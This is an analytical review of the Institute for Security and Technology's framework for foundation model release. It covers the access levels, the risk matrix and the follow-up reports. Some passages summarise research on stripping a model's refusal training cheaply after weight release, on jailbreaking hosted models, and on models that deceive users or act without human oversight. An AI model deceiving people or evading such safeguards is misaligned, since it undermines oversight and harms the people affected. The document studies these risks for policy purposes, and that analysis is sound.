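# The Institute for Security and Technology's "How Does Access Impact Risk?" framework for AI model release

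## The report and its seven levels of access

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023) is a report by Zoë Brammer for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank in Silicon Valley. It covers the release of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Some developers keep a model in-house, some let customers send it requests over the internet, and some post the entire model online for anyone to copy. Brammer sorted these practices into seven levels, which IST calls the gradient of access, and rated six kinds of risk at each level in a table called the risk matrix. IST intended the gradient and the matrix for policymakers considering regulation and AI labs choosing a business approach, as it explained in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024).

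### How IST made the report

The work took six months. IST staff did their own research, interviewed experts and sent a survey to people at leading AI labs, think tanks, governments and universities. They also held closed-door meetings with a working group of AI developers, researchers and practitioners. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that works on AI and data science, paid for the project.

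Brammer lists 15 contributors, including Markus Anderljung, Elizabeth Seger, Jeffrey Ladish, Nathan Lambert and Aviv Ovadya. Others in the group could not give their names publicly, and IST notes that members do not necessarily endorse everything in the text. The report also draws on earlier work by some contributors, such as a 2023 paper by Seger and others that provided its definition of a foundation model and its list of model components.

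The group settled the matrix over many rounds of debate. Brammer relied on the members' collective judgment where the literature had gaps, and flagged those gaps. The report does not include the survey's questions and answers, so readers cannot tell where or how much the members disagreed. IST called the conclusions preliminary. In its launch statement, *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), Ladish warned that nobody knew what models would be able to do a year later.

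The timing explains some of the interest. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model for researchers in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) and began to approve applicants case by case; about a week later the model leaked online. In July Meta and Microsoft released its successor, Llama 2, free to download for research and commercial use. Then on October 30 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. (NTIA went on to find too little evidence to justify restrictions, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct.)

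### What a developer can release

A model has several parts, which a developer can release separately. The architecture is code that specifies the model's structure. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training code trains the model, and inference code runs it once trained. Brammer also includes the algorithms that adjust the weights during training.

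That list covers only the parts that developers most often release, and it leaves out data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), which came out of a workshop held by Mozilla and Columbia University, gives data equal standing with code and weights. It divides data into the text or images for the main training run, the data for later fine-tuning, the records of human preferences and the data for evaluation. Leaving data out causes a problem at the top of IST's scale.

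For most users, the weights matter most. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and anyone who downloads the weights avoids that cost. Someone who wants to reproduce the model, or understand why it behaves as it does, will also want the data and the training code.

IST considers the terms "open" and "closed" too coarse because developers can share any combination of a model's parts with any group of people, on any terms. Meta called Llama 2 open source, yet its licence forbids using it to train other models and puts extra conditions on developers with more than 700 million users. Neither word describes that release well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same criticism for the current generation of downloadable models.

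### The seven levels

At Level 0, fully closed, outsiders get nothing. The developer keeps every part of the system to itself, or even to one team within the company. Brammer's examples are DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen. These are odd choices, since both companies had published technical papers on them, and a published paper is what defines the next level up. (Google has since sold access to later versions of Imagen.)

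At Level 1, paper publication, outsiders can read about the model but cannot use it. A paper may cover the training process, the code, the configuration settings and the measurements logged during training, and enough of this detail makes a copy much easier to build. The developer decides what goes into the paper but has no control after publication. How much a paper helps also depends on whether readers could have learned the same things elsewhere. Brammer borrows the idea of a "Goldilocks zone" from the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which the people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it alone. Brammer names no model for this level. Many models that people can use also have papers, so Level 1 is distinct from the other levels only if it means that the developer releases just a paper.

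Level 2, query API access, is the first level at which people can use the model. Software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model that stays on the developer's servers. Users see the outputs but learn little about how the model reached them. The developer can filter harmful requests, limit how many each user sends, and cut people off if a new danger appears. Some users get around the filters with clever prompts, which is known as jailbreaking, but they still don't have a copy of the model. The report's example is "ChatGPT-2", which never existed. ChatGPT would have fit Level 2, but the paper Brammer cites is about GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that doesn't fit because people could download it.

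Level 3, modular API access, is mainly for researchers. The model stays on the developer's servers, but users can also learn about its training methods or inputs, or examine selected components. The developer logs what users do, can revoke access, and prevents fine-tuning, which is further training to change a finished model's behaviour. A determined user might still infer enough to reverse engineer parts of the system. Brammer again cites GPT-2, along with GROVER, a 2019 model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps over nine months, from a version with 124 million parameters to one with 1.5 billion. Each step was a larger download, so the example shows caution about timing and has little to do with APIs.

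The biggest step on the scale comes after Level 3, when the model leaves the developer's servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what changes once the weights can be downloaded: more people get access, they can customise the model more deeply and run it on their own machines, and the developer can no longer withdraw it or monitor its use.

Level 4, gated downloadable access, requires users to apply or register before they download the model. The developer may therefore learn who they are, can make them accept terms of use, and can revoke their privileges. Brammer's example is OPT-175B, a language model that Meta offered in 2022. Gating does little once somebody shares a copy, as the LLaMA leak showed, but Brammer rates it as better than nothing.

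At Level 5, non-gated downloadable access, anyone can download the model without payment or terms of use. The developer may count downloads but has little idea who the users are or what they do with the model. The report again gives no example.

At Level 6, fully open access, every component is public and free to download, and the developer keeps no control. Brammer's examples are BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the volunteer research group BigScience, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI.

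### What IST took from Solaiman

Brammer drew on several researchers for the gradient, most of all on Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looked at generative systems from 2018 to 2022 and arranged their releases in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through an app or website, API access, downloadable, and fully open. IST kept the fully closed and fully open levels and revised most of the levels between them.

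The report drops Solaiman's staged release level. It merges hosted access into query API access, so a chat website and a programmer's connection now share a level, and it splits API access in two according to how much a researcher can see. It also makes papers a separate level, whereas Solaiman had counted them among the components that help others replicate a system.

IST also narrowed the role of gating. In Solaiman's scheme, a developer can add gating to hosted, API or downloadable access, but IST applies it only to downloads. This makes some sense, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can refuse anyone access at any time. But it puts an API open to every paying customer on the same level as one open to a dozen vetted partners, and losing that distinction seems a real drawback in a framework about who gets access.

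The table sets IST's levels beside Solaiman's and beside a similar scale from 2026. The matches are approximate.

| IST level | IST's examples | Solaiman | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Gopher, Imagen | Fully closed | Fully closed (Flamingo) |
| 1. Paper publication | None | No such level | No such level |
| 2. Query API | "ChatGPT-2" | Hosted access; API access | Hosted access (Midjourney v7); API access (Claude 4) |
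| 3. Modular API | GPT-2, GROVER | API access | No exact match |
| No such level | None | API access, with fine-tuning added | API access to fine-tuning (GPT-5) |
| 4. Gated download | OPT-175B | Downloadable, with gating | Open-weight, gated or not (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| 5. Non-gated download | None | Downloadable | Open-weight, gated or not (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| 6. Fully open | BLOOM, Mistral 7B | Fully open | Weights, data and code, with use restrictions (BLOOM) or without |

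### Where the definitions slip

The worst ambiguity is whether a downloadable model includes its weights. Brammer writes that developers who offer a download typically withhold some components, "such as the model's training datasets or model weights". Solaiman's equivalent passage mentions only the training data. Without the weights, whoever downloads the model must still pay to train it. Yet Brammer also warns that capable users can fine-tune a downloaded model and remove its safety features, which requires the weights. The sensible reading is that Levels 4 and 5 normally include them. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download whether or not the data and code are public, would then begin at Level 5. Read literally, though, Level 5 also covers a release of architecture code alone, which is much less worrying.

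Mistral 7B is an opposite example of the same confusion, since it has an open licence but undisclosed training data. In September 2023 Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) announced the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, for use "without restrictions". When a user asked on Hugging Face whether the training dataset was public, in *What was the dataset used to pretrain Mistral-7B?* (2023), a Mistral employee replied that it was not, two months before IST published its report. Mistral AI's help pages say that its datasets and training logic are still proprietary. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses releases component by component, notes that the Mistral 7B paper gives no details of the pretraining data either.

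By Brammer's definition, Mistral 7B belongs at Level 5. The error matters because four of the six risk ratings go up between Level 5 and Level 6. It also suggests that the working group may have had a looser definition of "fully open", something like weights that anyone can take and use freely. That would explain why Level 5 has no example, since few models would fit there under the looser definition.

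BLOOM fits IST's top level better because BigScience released the data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts BLOOM one step below fully open because its licence restricts some uses, but IST's top level has no criterion for licence terms.

Brammer raises irreversibility only at Level 6, where developers find it "impossible" to walk a release back. In practice, a release becomes irreversible at the first public download of the weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that determined users can still find copies stored or reposted elsewhere.

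Some newer models fit the gradient better than others. Anthropic's Claude 4, from 2025, clearly fits Level 2. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights but without its training data, belongs at Level 5, as do the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released that August. Llama 4 is harder to place, because Level 5 rules out terms of use and Meta's licences impose them. If customers can fine-tune GPT-5 through the API, as the 2026 report's scale indicates, it fits no level, because Level 2 offers only outputs, Level 3 excludes fine-tuning, and Level 4 requires the model to be downloadable. This gap was foreseeable, since Solaiman had mentioned fine-tuning through an API in February 2023.

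IST acknowledges that the gradient is "necessarily reductive" and leaves out the timing of a release and limits on distribution other than gating. Timing can matter a good deal. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, which cut short whatever safety work the delay was for.

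The levels also leave out cost, although Brammer mentions that large models need hardware most people lack. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that a release decision determines only what is available, and that who can make use of it depends on money, technical skill and the model's usefulness. They estimate that running the full DeepSeek v3 locally takes eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost at least $256,000, not including servers. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning one trained to imitate it, runs on a personal computer. Anyone can download either model, and IST's gradient does not distinguish between them.

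## How six kinds of risk are rated at each level

Brammer uses a scale with five steps: low, low-medium, medium, medium-high and high. The matrix itself is a grid of coloured cells, and the ratings appear in words only in the pages after it. The table below follows those words. (Colours are easy to misread. Nihill, in *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks*, a news story on the report, gave malicious use at Level 3 as low-medium, where Brammer's text has medium.)

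| Risk | Source | 0. Fully closed | 1. Paper | 2. Query API | 3. Modular API | 4. Gated download | 5. Non-gated download | 6. Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Upstream | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Downstream | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Upstream | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
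| Compliance failure | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium or medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Both | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Upstream | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Five of the six ratings are low at Level 0 and high at Level 6. The sixth, bias, is not low at Level 0 and not high at Level 6. The ratings change most between Levels 3 and 4, where five go up and capability overhang goes up by three steps.

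### Upstream and downstream risk

The second column shows where Brammer thinks each risk comes from. Upstream risk comes from the model itself, through the developer's choices in design, training or tuning, while downstream risk comes from what a user or another third party does with the model.

The "upstream" and "downstream" labels indicate whose behaviour a technical fix or a law would have to change. They also affect the ratings, because Brammer assumes that leading labs have more money, computing power and expertise than users, including organised malicious groups. Upstream risk therefore tends to build up when a developer fails to act, and downstream risk when a user does something harmful. The less time, money or skill a user needs at a given level of access, the greater the downstream risk.

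Some of the upstream and downstream labels are debatable. A race to the bottom happens when rival labs react to a release, and those labs are third parties, so "downstream" would fit Brammer's definition at least as well. Capability overhang is upstream because the unforeseen ability is in the model, but its rating jumps at Level 4 because of what users do after downloading the model. IST has also labeled the human out of the loop risk inconsistently. Brammer calls it both upstream and downstream, while Kangeter (2024), in IST's follow-up report *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, lists it as an example of downstream risk.

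This matters because Brammer uses the labels to argue for caution. She writes that most benefits of open access are downstream, so users, labs and regulators must put in time and resources to realise them. Most of the risks, she writes, are at least partly upstream or need only one person or a small group to misuse a model. Five of the six rows count as at least partly upstream, but only three would if the race and human-out-of-the-loop rows moved downstream.

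### Race to the bottom

This row rates the risk that labs will cut corners on safety, security and ethics to release models sooner. Brammer assumes a "winner takes all" market, in which a widely adopted model gains market share and future profits at its competitors' expense. The rating then depends mostly on how much rivals can learn from a release.

A paper gets a medium rating because a rival can learn from it what a model can do and where to save effort in building a competitor. A query API gets a low rating because it gives the rival only outputs, and working backwards from those is expensive. The rating returns to medium for modular APIs, since a rival may be able to infer some of the parts that the developer held back.

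Downloads raise the rating further because every lab has to beat the best downloadable model. Gating lowers the risk slightly because the developer can refuse to give the model to competitors, so Level 4 is rated medium-high and Level 5 is rated high.

The low rating for query APIs seems inconsistent with the rest of the report. Brammer describes an "all-out race" among leading labs in 2023, and notes that the companies building the most advanced language models tended to offer them through products and APIs. A popular product puts pressure on competitors even if they learn nothing about how it works. The row doesn't account for this pressure, only for what others can learn from a release.

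The ratings also depend heavily on the assumption that the market will have a single winner. Brammer states this assumption openly and calls race dynamics complex and hard to predict, but gives no ratings for a market with several winners. Free models might even weaken the incentive to race by making first place less profitable.

### Malicious use

Malicious use covers fraud, disinformation campaigns, surveillance by authoritarian states, attacks on critical infrastructure and conflict between states. The risk is rated low for closed models and papers, because a malicious actor would still have to build or reverse engineer the model. It rises to low-medium for query APIs, where users can try jailbreaking, and to medium for modular APIs, where seeing more of the model may save malicious actors work. The rating is medium-high at Levels 4 and 5, where they have a copy of the model, and reaches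 high only at Level 6.

Brammer's evidence for that last step is an experiment by Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), reported in *BadLlama*. For less than $200, they removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a model Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model kept its general capabilities. They concluded that this kind of training does not prevent misuse once the weights are public. In 2025, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, still described the safeguards on open-weight models as brittle.

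The experiment is good evidence that a model's refusals can be removed after a public release. It does not measure how much harm someone could do with the altered model, or how much of that harm would go beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible (the marginal risk).

It is also evidence about the wrong level, because Llama 2 was not fully open. According to Meta's *Llama 2* page on Hugging Face, users had to accept a licence and use policy before requesting access. The European Open Source AI Index found that Meta had not disclosed the data for the base model. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, rated Llama 2 "weights available", below BLOOM on their scale of openness.

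Llama 2 belongs at Level 4 on IST's scale, though having to request access was not much of an obstacle. Meta promised to process requests within one or two days. In *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023), it reported more than 150,000 requests in the first week.

The researchers did not need a fully open model to remove the safeguards, so if the experiment justifies a high rating at Level 6, it also justifies one at Levels 4 and 5. Another reason for the final step would make my reading less of a problem for the matrix, but Brammer writes only that malicious actors are free to develop, tweak and fine-tune fully open models, as far as their resources allow.

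Jeffrey Ladish, one of the four people who ran the experiment, is a listed contributor to the IST report. Brammer cites the study without mentioning this. The connection doesn't invalidate the result, but readers should know that the study came from inside the working group.

### Capability overhang

IST uses the term "capability overhang" for abilities that a model's developer did not foresee. Brammer's examples include new prompting techniques that improve a model's performance, and a user who got ChatGPT to simulate a computer. The rating depends on how likely such an ability is to appear, whether it could increase other risks such as malicious use, and whether the developer is likely to find and deal with it before it does harm.

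The overhang rating is low for closed models, because the developer can manage whatever it finds. It rises to low-medium when the developer publishes a paper and falls back to low for both kinds of API. Brammer doubts that outsiders would discover an overhang by reading a paper, but the developer cannot control what they do with the information. With an API, the developer keeps control of the model, so a surprise is unlikely to go unnoticed or to spread.

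Once users can download a model, they can fine-tune it and build on each other's work. This makes new abilities more likely, and the developer may never hear about them. The risk rating therefore jumps to medium-high, and then rises to high at Level 6, where more people can work on the model.

The low rating for APIs makes sense only as a judgment about developers' control. The working group concluded that outsiders make most overhang discoveries by examining or using released models, and the ChatGPT example came from a hosted model. People therefore do find overhangs through APIs, and the low rating assumes that developers are watching closely.

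The same finding casts doubt on the low rating that closed models get for unknown abilities. If outsiders make most of the discoveries, a model that no outsider has had access to may have abilities that nobody knows about. The low rating also seems to conflict with Brammer's general rule that unknowns amplify risk. The bias ratings follow that rule, since closed models get medium-high for bias partly because they may contain unknown biases.

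### Compliance failure and the human out of the loop

Compliance failure is the breakdown of the technical, legal and policy controls on a model's use. Brammer rates it low from Level 0 to Level 3, because the developer enforces the rules. The risk rises when users can download the model, since it then runs on servers that the developer cannot monitor. It is high for fully open models, which users can alter and spread beyond the reach of any authority.

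The report says the risk rises to medium at Levels 4 and 5, but two sentences later it rates Level 5 medium-high because the absence of gating dilutes the controls further. Brammer probably meant medium-high, since the later sentence is specifically about Level 5. IST uploaded another copy of the report in October 2024 with the same wording.

The low rating for compliance failure at Level 2 is a more serious problem. Jailbreaking is a compliance failure by IST's definition because it defeats a technical control on a model's use, but Brammer counts it under malicious use instead. Bommasani and colleagues warned in the same month that closed models were also vulnerable to misuse because their safeguards could not withstand deliberate attacks.

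The human-out-of-the-loop row covers systems that act on their own decisions without human verification, deceive users without being told to, or improve or copy themselves. Brammer thinks this risk depends mainly on the developer's intentions and how it designs the model. Access matters because someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it to behave in these ways or remove safeguards against them. The risk is rated low through Level 3, medium for gated downloads, medium-high for ungated downloads and high for fully open models.

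If Level 5 is rated medium-high for compliance failure, the two rows are identical at all seven levels. Both mostly follow how much control the developer keeps, so the second row adds little information about access.

Brammer says the human-out-of-the-loop ratings are the working group's best estimate, because no known study had identified such outcomes. But in defining the category, she cites a 2023 experiment in which language models deceived their users under pressure, and Gorilla, a model from the University of California, Berkeley, that calls software tools without a human in the loop. She may have meant only that nobody had seen these abilities cause harm outside a laboratory.

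### Reinforcing bias

The last row covers the risk that a model entrenches prejudice and economic inequality through biased training data or flawed design. Wider access exposes more people to the bias, but it also lets more people find and report it.

Closed models are rated medium-high for bias because outsiders cannot inspect them and the developer may build them into products that pass the bias on. The rating falls to low if the developer publishes a paper and is honest in it about the likely causes of bias. Query APIs get the only high rating because a very large number of people may receive biased outputs without being able to see how the model produced them. Modular APIs are rated medium-high because they have fewer users, who are more expert and less likely to accept an output blindly.

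Downloadable models have a medium rating. Users can inspect them more closely, and Brammer expected fewer people to use them because of the hardware required. However, people may keep using an old version after the developer releases a corrected one. Fully open models offer the most transparency, but the rating stays at medium because the developer cannot find people still running the biased version.

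The low rating for papers is hard to defend. Publishing a paper doesn't make a model less biased or take products built on it off the market. If those products justify a medium-high rating at Level 0, they should still contribute to the rating at Level 1.

The hardware argument is also weaker now that small models run on personal computers. It was incomplete even in 2023, because a company could download a model once and serve it to the public. Brammer's own history of the field mentions HuggingChat, a public chatbot that Hugging Face based on Meta's LLaMA.

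### What the LLaMA leak changes

The 2023 LLaMA leak is a convenient test because only access to the model changed. Meta's case-by-case approvals had put LLaMA at Level 4. Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* that someone posted the model on the forum 4chan on March 3. After that, anyone could download it and tamper with it (Fortune, 2023). Meta had not dropped its terms, but in practice LLaMA had moved to Level 5.

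Three ratings go up by one step. Race to the bottom goes from medium-high to high, and compliance failure and human out of the loop both go from medium to medium-high. Capability overhang and malicious use stay at medium-high, and bias stays at medium. It is surprising that malicious use doesn't go up, because misuse was people's main worry about the leak.

In June 2023 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. In their letter, which Hawley's office posted as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they criticised Meta for "seemingly minimal" protections and asked how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. The misuse they could cite after three months was modest. People had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

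The rating may be unchanged because Level 4 already includes the chance of a leak, which Brammer gives as a reason why gating does little against misuse. Including that chance is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a model behind a gate, but less helpful to someone who wants to know how much a leak increased the risk. The rating steps may also be too coarse to show the difference.

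Brammer's history offers some support for the ratings in the race row. After the leak, developers produced many variants of LLaMA, with major developments only days apart, and in May 2023 a leaked Google memo alleged that open-source models were "lapping" the company. These events are evidence of faster development, which fits the idea of a rising baseline, but they are not evidence that any lab neglected safety to keep up.

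### What the ratings rest on

The pages that explain the matrix have five footnotes. Only one cites an experiment, the Llama 2 one. The others cite an explainer on jailbreaking, a consultancy's article on ChatGPT, a news report on ChatGPT's user numbers and an opinion piece in favour of open-source AI. The ratings in the race and compliance rows have no citations. Brammer cites much more research when she defines the risks, but most of it shows that a risk is plausible, not how it varies with access.

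The ratings rest on the working group's judgment, as Brammer acknowledges most clearly in the overhang and human-out-of-the-loop rows. Expert judgment is a reasonable starting point for a new subject.

The scale is ordinal, so it ranks the ratings without measuring the distance between them. "High" is worse than "medium-high", but Brammer attaches no probability or amount of harm to either, so adding up or averaging a column would be meaningless. The ratings apply to levels, not particular models, so a weak model and a very capable one get the same row of ratings if their developers release them in the same way.

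Comparing ratings across rows can also mislead, because the rows measure different things. Query APIs are rated high for bias largely because so many people use them. Those users could also try jailbreaking, but malicious use is rated only low-medium at that level because that row depends on how much each malicious user can do. Some rows also overlap. For example, Brammer counts an overhang as more dangerous if it could lead to malicious use, which has its own row.

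The ratings at the top of the scale have the weakest support. Four ratings go up between Levels 5 and 6, but most of the reasons Brammer gives apply to both levels. At Level 5, users can already fine-tune a non-gated download and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. Level 6 adds the remaining components, such as training data, but Brammer does not explain how these make misuse or loss of control more likely. Brammer also gives no separate reason for the final step in the human-out-of-the-loop row. If the group thought of "fully open" as freely usable weights, as the Mistral 7B example suggests, the high ratings may describe Level 5.

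Brammer's summary also simplifies the matrix. She concludes that "only" the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates as access increases, and lists capability overhang among the risks that increase. But by her own ratings, overhang and race to the bottom, two of the six risks, are both lower for a query API than for a published paper. A developer who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that publishing a paper is always more cautious than offering an API.

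## What IST recommended, from 2023 to 2026

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* recommends very little, although it is aimed partly at policymakers. Most of its suggestions are in one paragraph of the conclusion, where Brammer argues that there are ways to prevent a monopoly besides opening up models. Developers could use structured access, by which she means gradually giving researchers access to more of a model's components. They could also limit how many requests each user sends, or restrict who can download a model. Governments could make developers and users liable for harm. At the end of the report, she adds voluntary agreements between leading labs and leaves the choice among these measures to the next phase of the project.

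Brammer sets no threshold above which a model should stay off the internet, but her technical measures more or less imply one. Rate limits work only if the model is on the developer's servers. Structured access, as she describes it, mostly means moving from Level 2 to Level 3, and gating defines Level 4. None of the three is available at Levels 5 and 6, so a developer who relied on them would stop at a gated download. Brammer doesn't say this outright, but she warns that unmediated access may create "entire categories of risk that cannot be rolled back".

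She also points out, without proposing a solution, that regulating developers becomes less effective once users have their own copies of a model, and that any law restricting access would have to deal with models from other countries. Her example is Falcon 40B, which a research council in Abu Dhabi had already released.

### Brammer's argument for caution

Brammer argues for restraint because the benefits are slow and mostly downstream, while the risks are either partly upstream or ones that a few people could bring about. The point about benefits is fair. For example, AI that finds software vulnerabilities improves security only if organisations also reorganise how they fix them.

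The point about risks is weaker because her description of them excludes little. It fits all six rows, since malicious use, the only row without an upstream label, is the obvious case of harm that one person can cause.

The labels also don't establish that risks arrive faster than benefits. "Upstream" describes where a risk starts, not how soon it causes harm. Brammer says upstream risk builds up when developers fail to act, so a developer could reduce some of it without restricting access. Bias is also an upstream risk, but its worst rating is for a query API, so the bias ratings are no reason to prefer hosted models to downloadable ones.

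The argument is most convincing for malicious use, which is only one row of the matrix. A fraudster can start using a model as soon as it is downloaded, while a hospital first has to test the same model, train its staff and satisfy regulators.

### The lifecycle report

The next phase began with a working group meeting in January 2024. It led in June to *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, in which Kangeter took up one of the six risks, malicious use. Experts had told IST that policymakers needed to understand the goals behind risk mitigation as well as the measures themselves, so he starts with five principles:

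- Balance innovation against caution.
- Share responsibility among policymakers, developers, users and civil society.
- Keep models accurate, and do not censor or alter facts to make outputs more agreeable.
- Regulate only in ways that are technically feasible.
- Keep oversight continuous, and update it as the technology changes.

Few people would object to most of these. Kangeter uses the fourth, however, to argue against including measures that merely look good. If no effective measure exists at some stage, he would rather leave a gap.

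He then divides the life of an AI system into seven stages. Developers collect and prepare data, design the model's architecture, train and evaluate the model, and deploy it. They or other companies build applications on it and design how users interact with those applications. The last stage is monitoring and maintaining the system.

The report's best idea is to separate where a risk arises from where someone can reduce it. Upstream mitigations apply to a model's development and training, while downstream ones apply to its release, fine-tuning by third parties, applications and users. Malicious use is a downstream risk, but a developer can make it harder upstream by removing dangerous material from the training data. This distinction corrects an assumption that readers could easily have drawn from the 2023 report, that a downstream risk needs a downstream solution.

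Working group members also saw a legal use for the distinction. Under existing liability law, a court might ask whether a developer could have foreseen the harm from releasing an open model. A focus on upstream risks might help identify foreseeable harms and so clarify the developer's duty of care.

Kangeter's evidence on malicious use is less helpful on the question of access, because his many examples show that people misuse AI but not that open release makes misuse worse. In one, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Several others do not involve foundation models at all, such as China's facial recognition cameras, predictive policing software and a Turkish-made autonomous drone in Libya.

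The most relevant example is OpenAI's May 2024 report that groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its hosted models for influence operations, including fake accounts and social media comments in several languages. The groups struggled to attract real engagement, and OpenAI stopped them. Kangeter points out that the maker of an open model could not have stopped them. This is a good argument about control after release, but the case also shows misuse at Level 2, where the risk in the 2023 matrix is only low-medium.

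### What still works after the weights are public

The recommendations fill five pages, with 24 entries sorted by stage and marked as policy or technical. A few appear more than once (legal protection for whistleblowers comes up at three stages). Each entry has tags for the kinds of malicious use it might reduce but not for the access levels at which it works, so a policymaker can't look up which recommendations apply to a Level 5 release.

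Kangeter discusses openness separately. He argues, sensibly, that restrictions on use are hard to enforce once anyone can download and modify a model, so for open models he would concentrate on the stages before release. He recommends responsible data collection and preparation, mandatory red teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) and transparency about development.

The table covers eight of Kangeter's measures and what happens to each after the weights become public. The last column is an assessment based on how the measures work, not one of his findings.

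| Stage | Measure | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Disclose where training data came from | Still works |
| Data | Remove suspicious or malicious data before training | Still helps, but users can fine-tune the model on data of their own |
| Architecture | Security standards to stop theft of the model | No longer protects those weights |
| Training and evaluation | Red teaming | Helps if the developer acts on the results before release |
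| Deployment | Monitor the model for misuse | Works only where the host chooses to do it |
| Application | Restrict what developers may build | Can work on app stores and established companies, but not on anonymous users |
| User interaction | Prosecute crimes under existing law | Still works if police can identify the offender |
| Monitoring | Channels for reporting misuse | People can still report, but the developer can't withdraw the model |

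The recommendation on red teaming needs the most qualification. Kangeter wants developers to use the results to strengthen security and fix vulnerabilities. With a hosted model, a developer can respond to a bad result by training the model to refuse, adding a filter and watching for further attempts. With an open model, users can skip the filter and cheaply remove the refusals, as the Llama 2 experiment had already shown. Testers should therefore attack the model in the ways someone who downloads it could, including by fine-tuning it. If the model fails these tests, the safest response may be to withhold the weights, which a rule that only requires testing does not oblige the developer to do.

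Developers seem to have made little progress on this kind of testing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open-weight ones. They proposed four approaches and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models, released from January 2025 to April 2026, against them. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The researchers chose the standard themselves, so a low score does not mean that a developer did no testing. Still, this is a poor result for the measure that matters most once downstream controls are gone.

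### From access to single risks

After June 2024, IST mostly worked on specific risks and uses of AI. Brammer had set aside the question of whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity, and promised a separate project on it. Jennifer Tang, Tiffany Saade and Steve Kelly addressed the question in October 2024 in *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity: Shifting the Offense-Defense Balance*.

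IST next studied compliance failure, in two parts. In *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) addressed the problem that nobody had settled what AI companies had to comply with. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. They looked for lessons in 11 disasters and scandals from other industries, interviewed more than 20 experts and searched databases of AI incidents and lawsuits.

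They sorted the historical failures into three types, which can overlap:

- **Institutional failures** come from leaders who do not create a culture of compliance or the policies to support it. Examples are Lehman Brothers, Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.
- **Procedural failures** occur when an organisation has policies but its procedures and training don't match them, as at Chernobyl.
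- **Performance failures** occur when an employee does not follow a process or an automated system does not work as intended. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

The cases are vivid, and the lessons are reasonable: companies should test products properly, let independent evaluators check them and not sacrifice safety to get to market first. But the selection includes only cases that went badly wrong. It offers no comparison with companies that cut the same corners and got away with it, or that followed the rules and failed anyway. Without those comparisons, the cases illustrate how compliance breaks down but can't show which safeguards would have made the most difference.

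### A new meaning for compliance failure

The 2023 report used "compliance failure" to mean the breakdown of controls on a model's use. Tkeshelashvili and Saade say the report defined it as "the inability or unwillingness to adhere" to safety procedures, verification mechanisms and legal requirements, which is a fair paraphrase, but the quoted phrase does not appear there. They replace this with a much broader definition that covers failure to align with existing laws, government guidance, international norms, technical standards, voluntary commitments or an organisation's own policies, including confidential ones.

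This changes how the risk relates to access. Under the old meaning, the risk rises as the developer loses control of the model, which is why Brammer rated it low up to Level 3. The new meaning includes breaking the law, which a developer can do even while keeping everything on its own servers.

The 2023 ratings for compliance failure do not carry over to the new definition, as IST's own AI cases show. iTutorGroup settled a US government lawsuit over recruitment software that automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, faced about $110 million in European fines for violating data protection law. Neither case involved people downloading a model. IST did not provide replacement ratings by access level in its second phase of work on this risk.

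The new definition also has problems. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a confidential policy. The definition puts a missed voluntary commitment in the same category as a crime, although the authors acknowledge that severity varies. Its performance failure category seems to cover any automated system that malfunctions, even if it breaks no rule.
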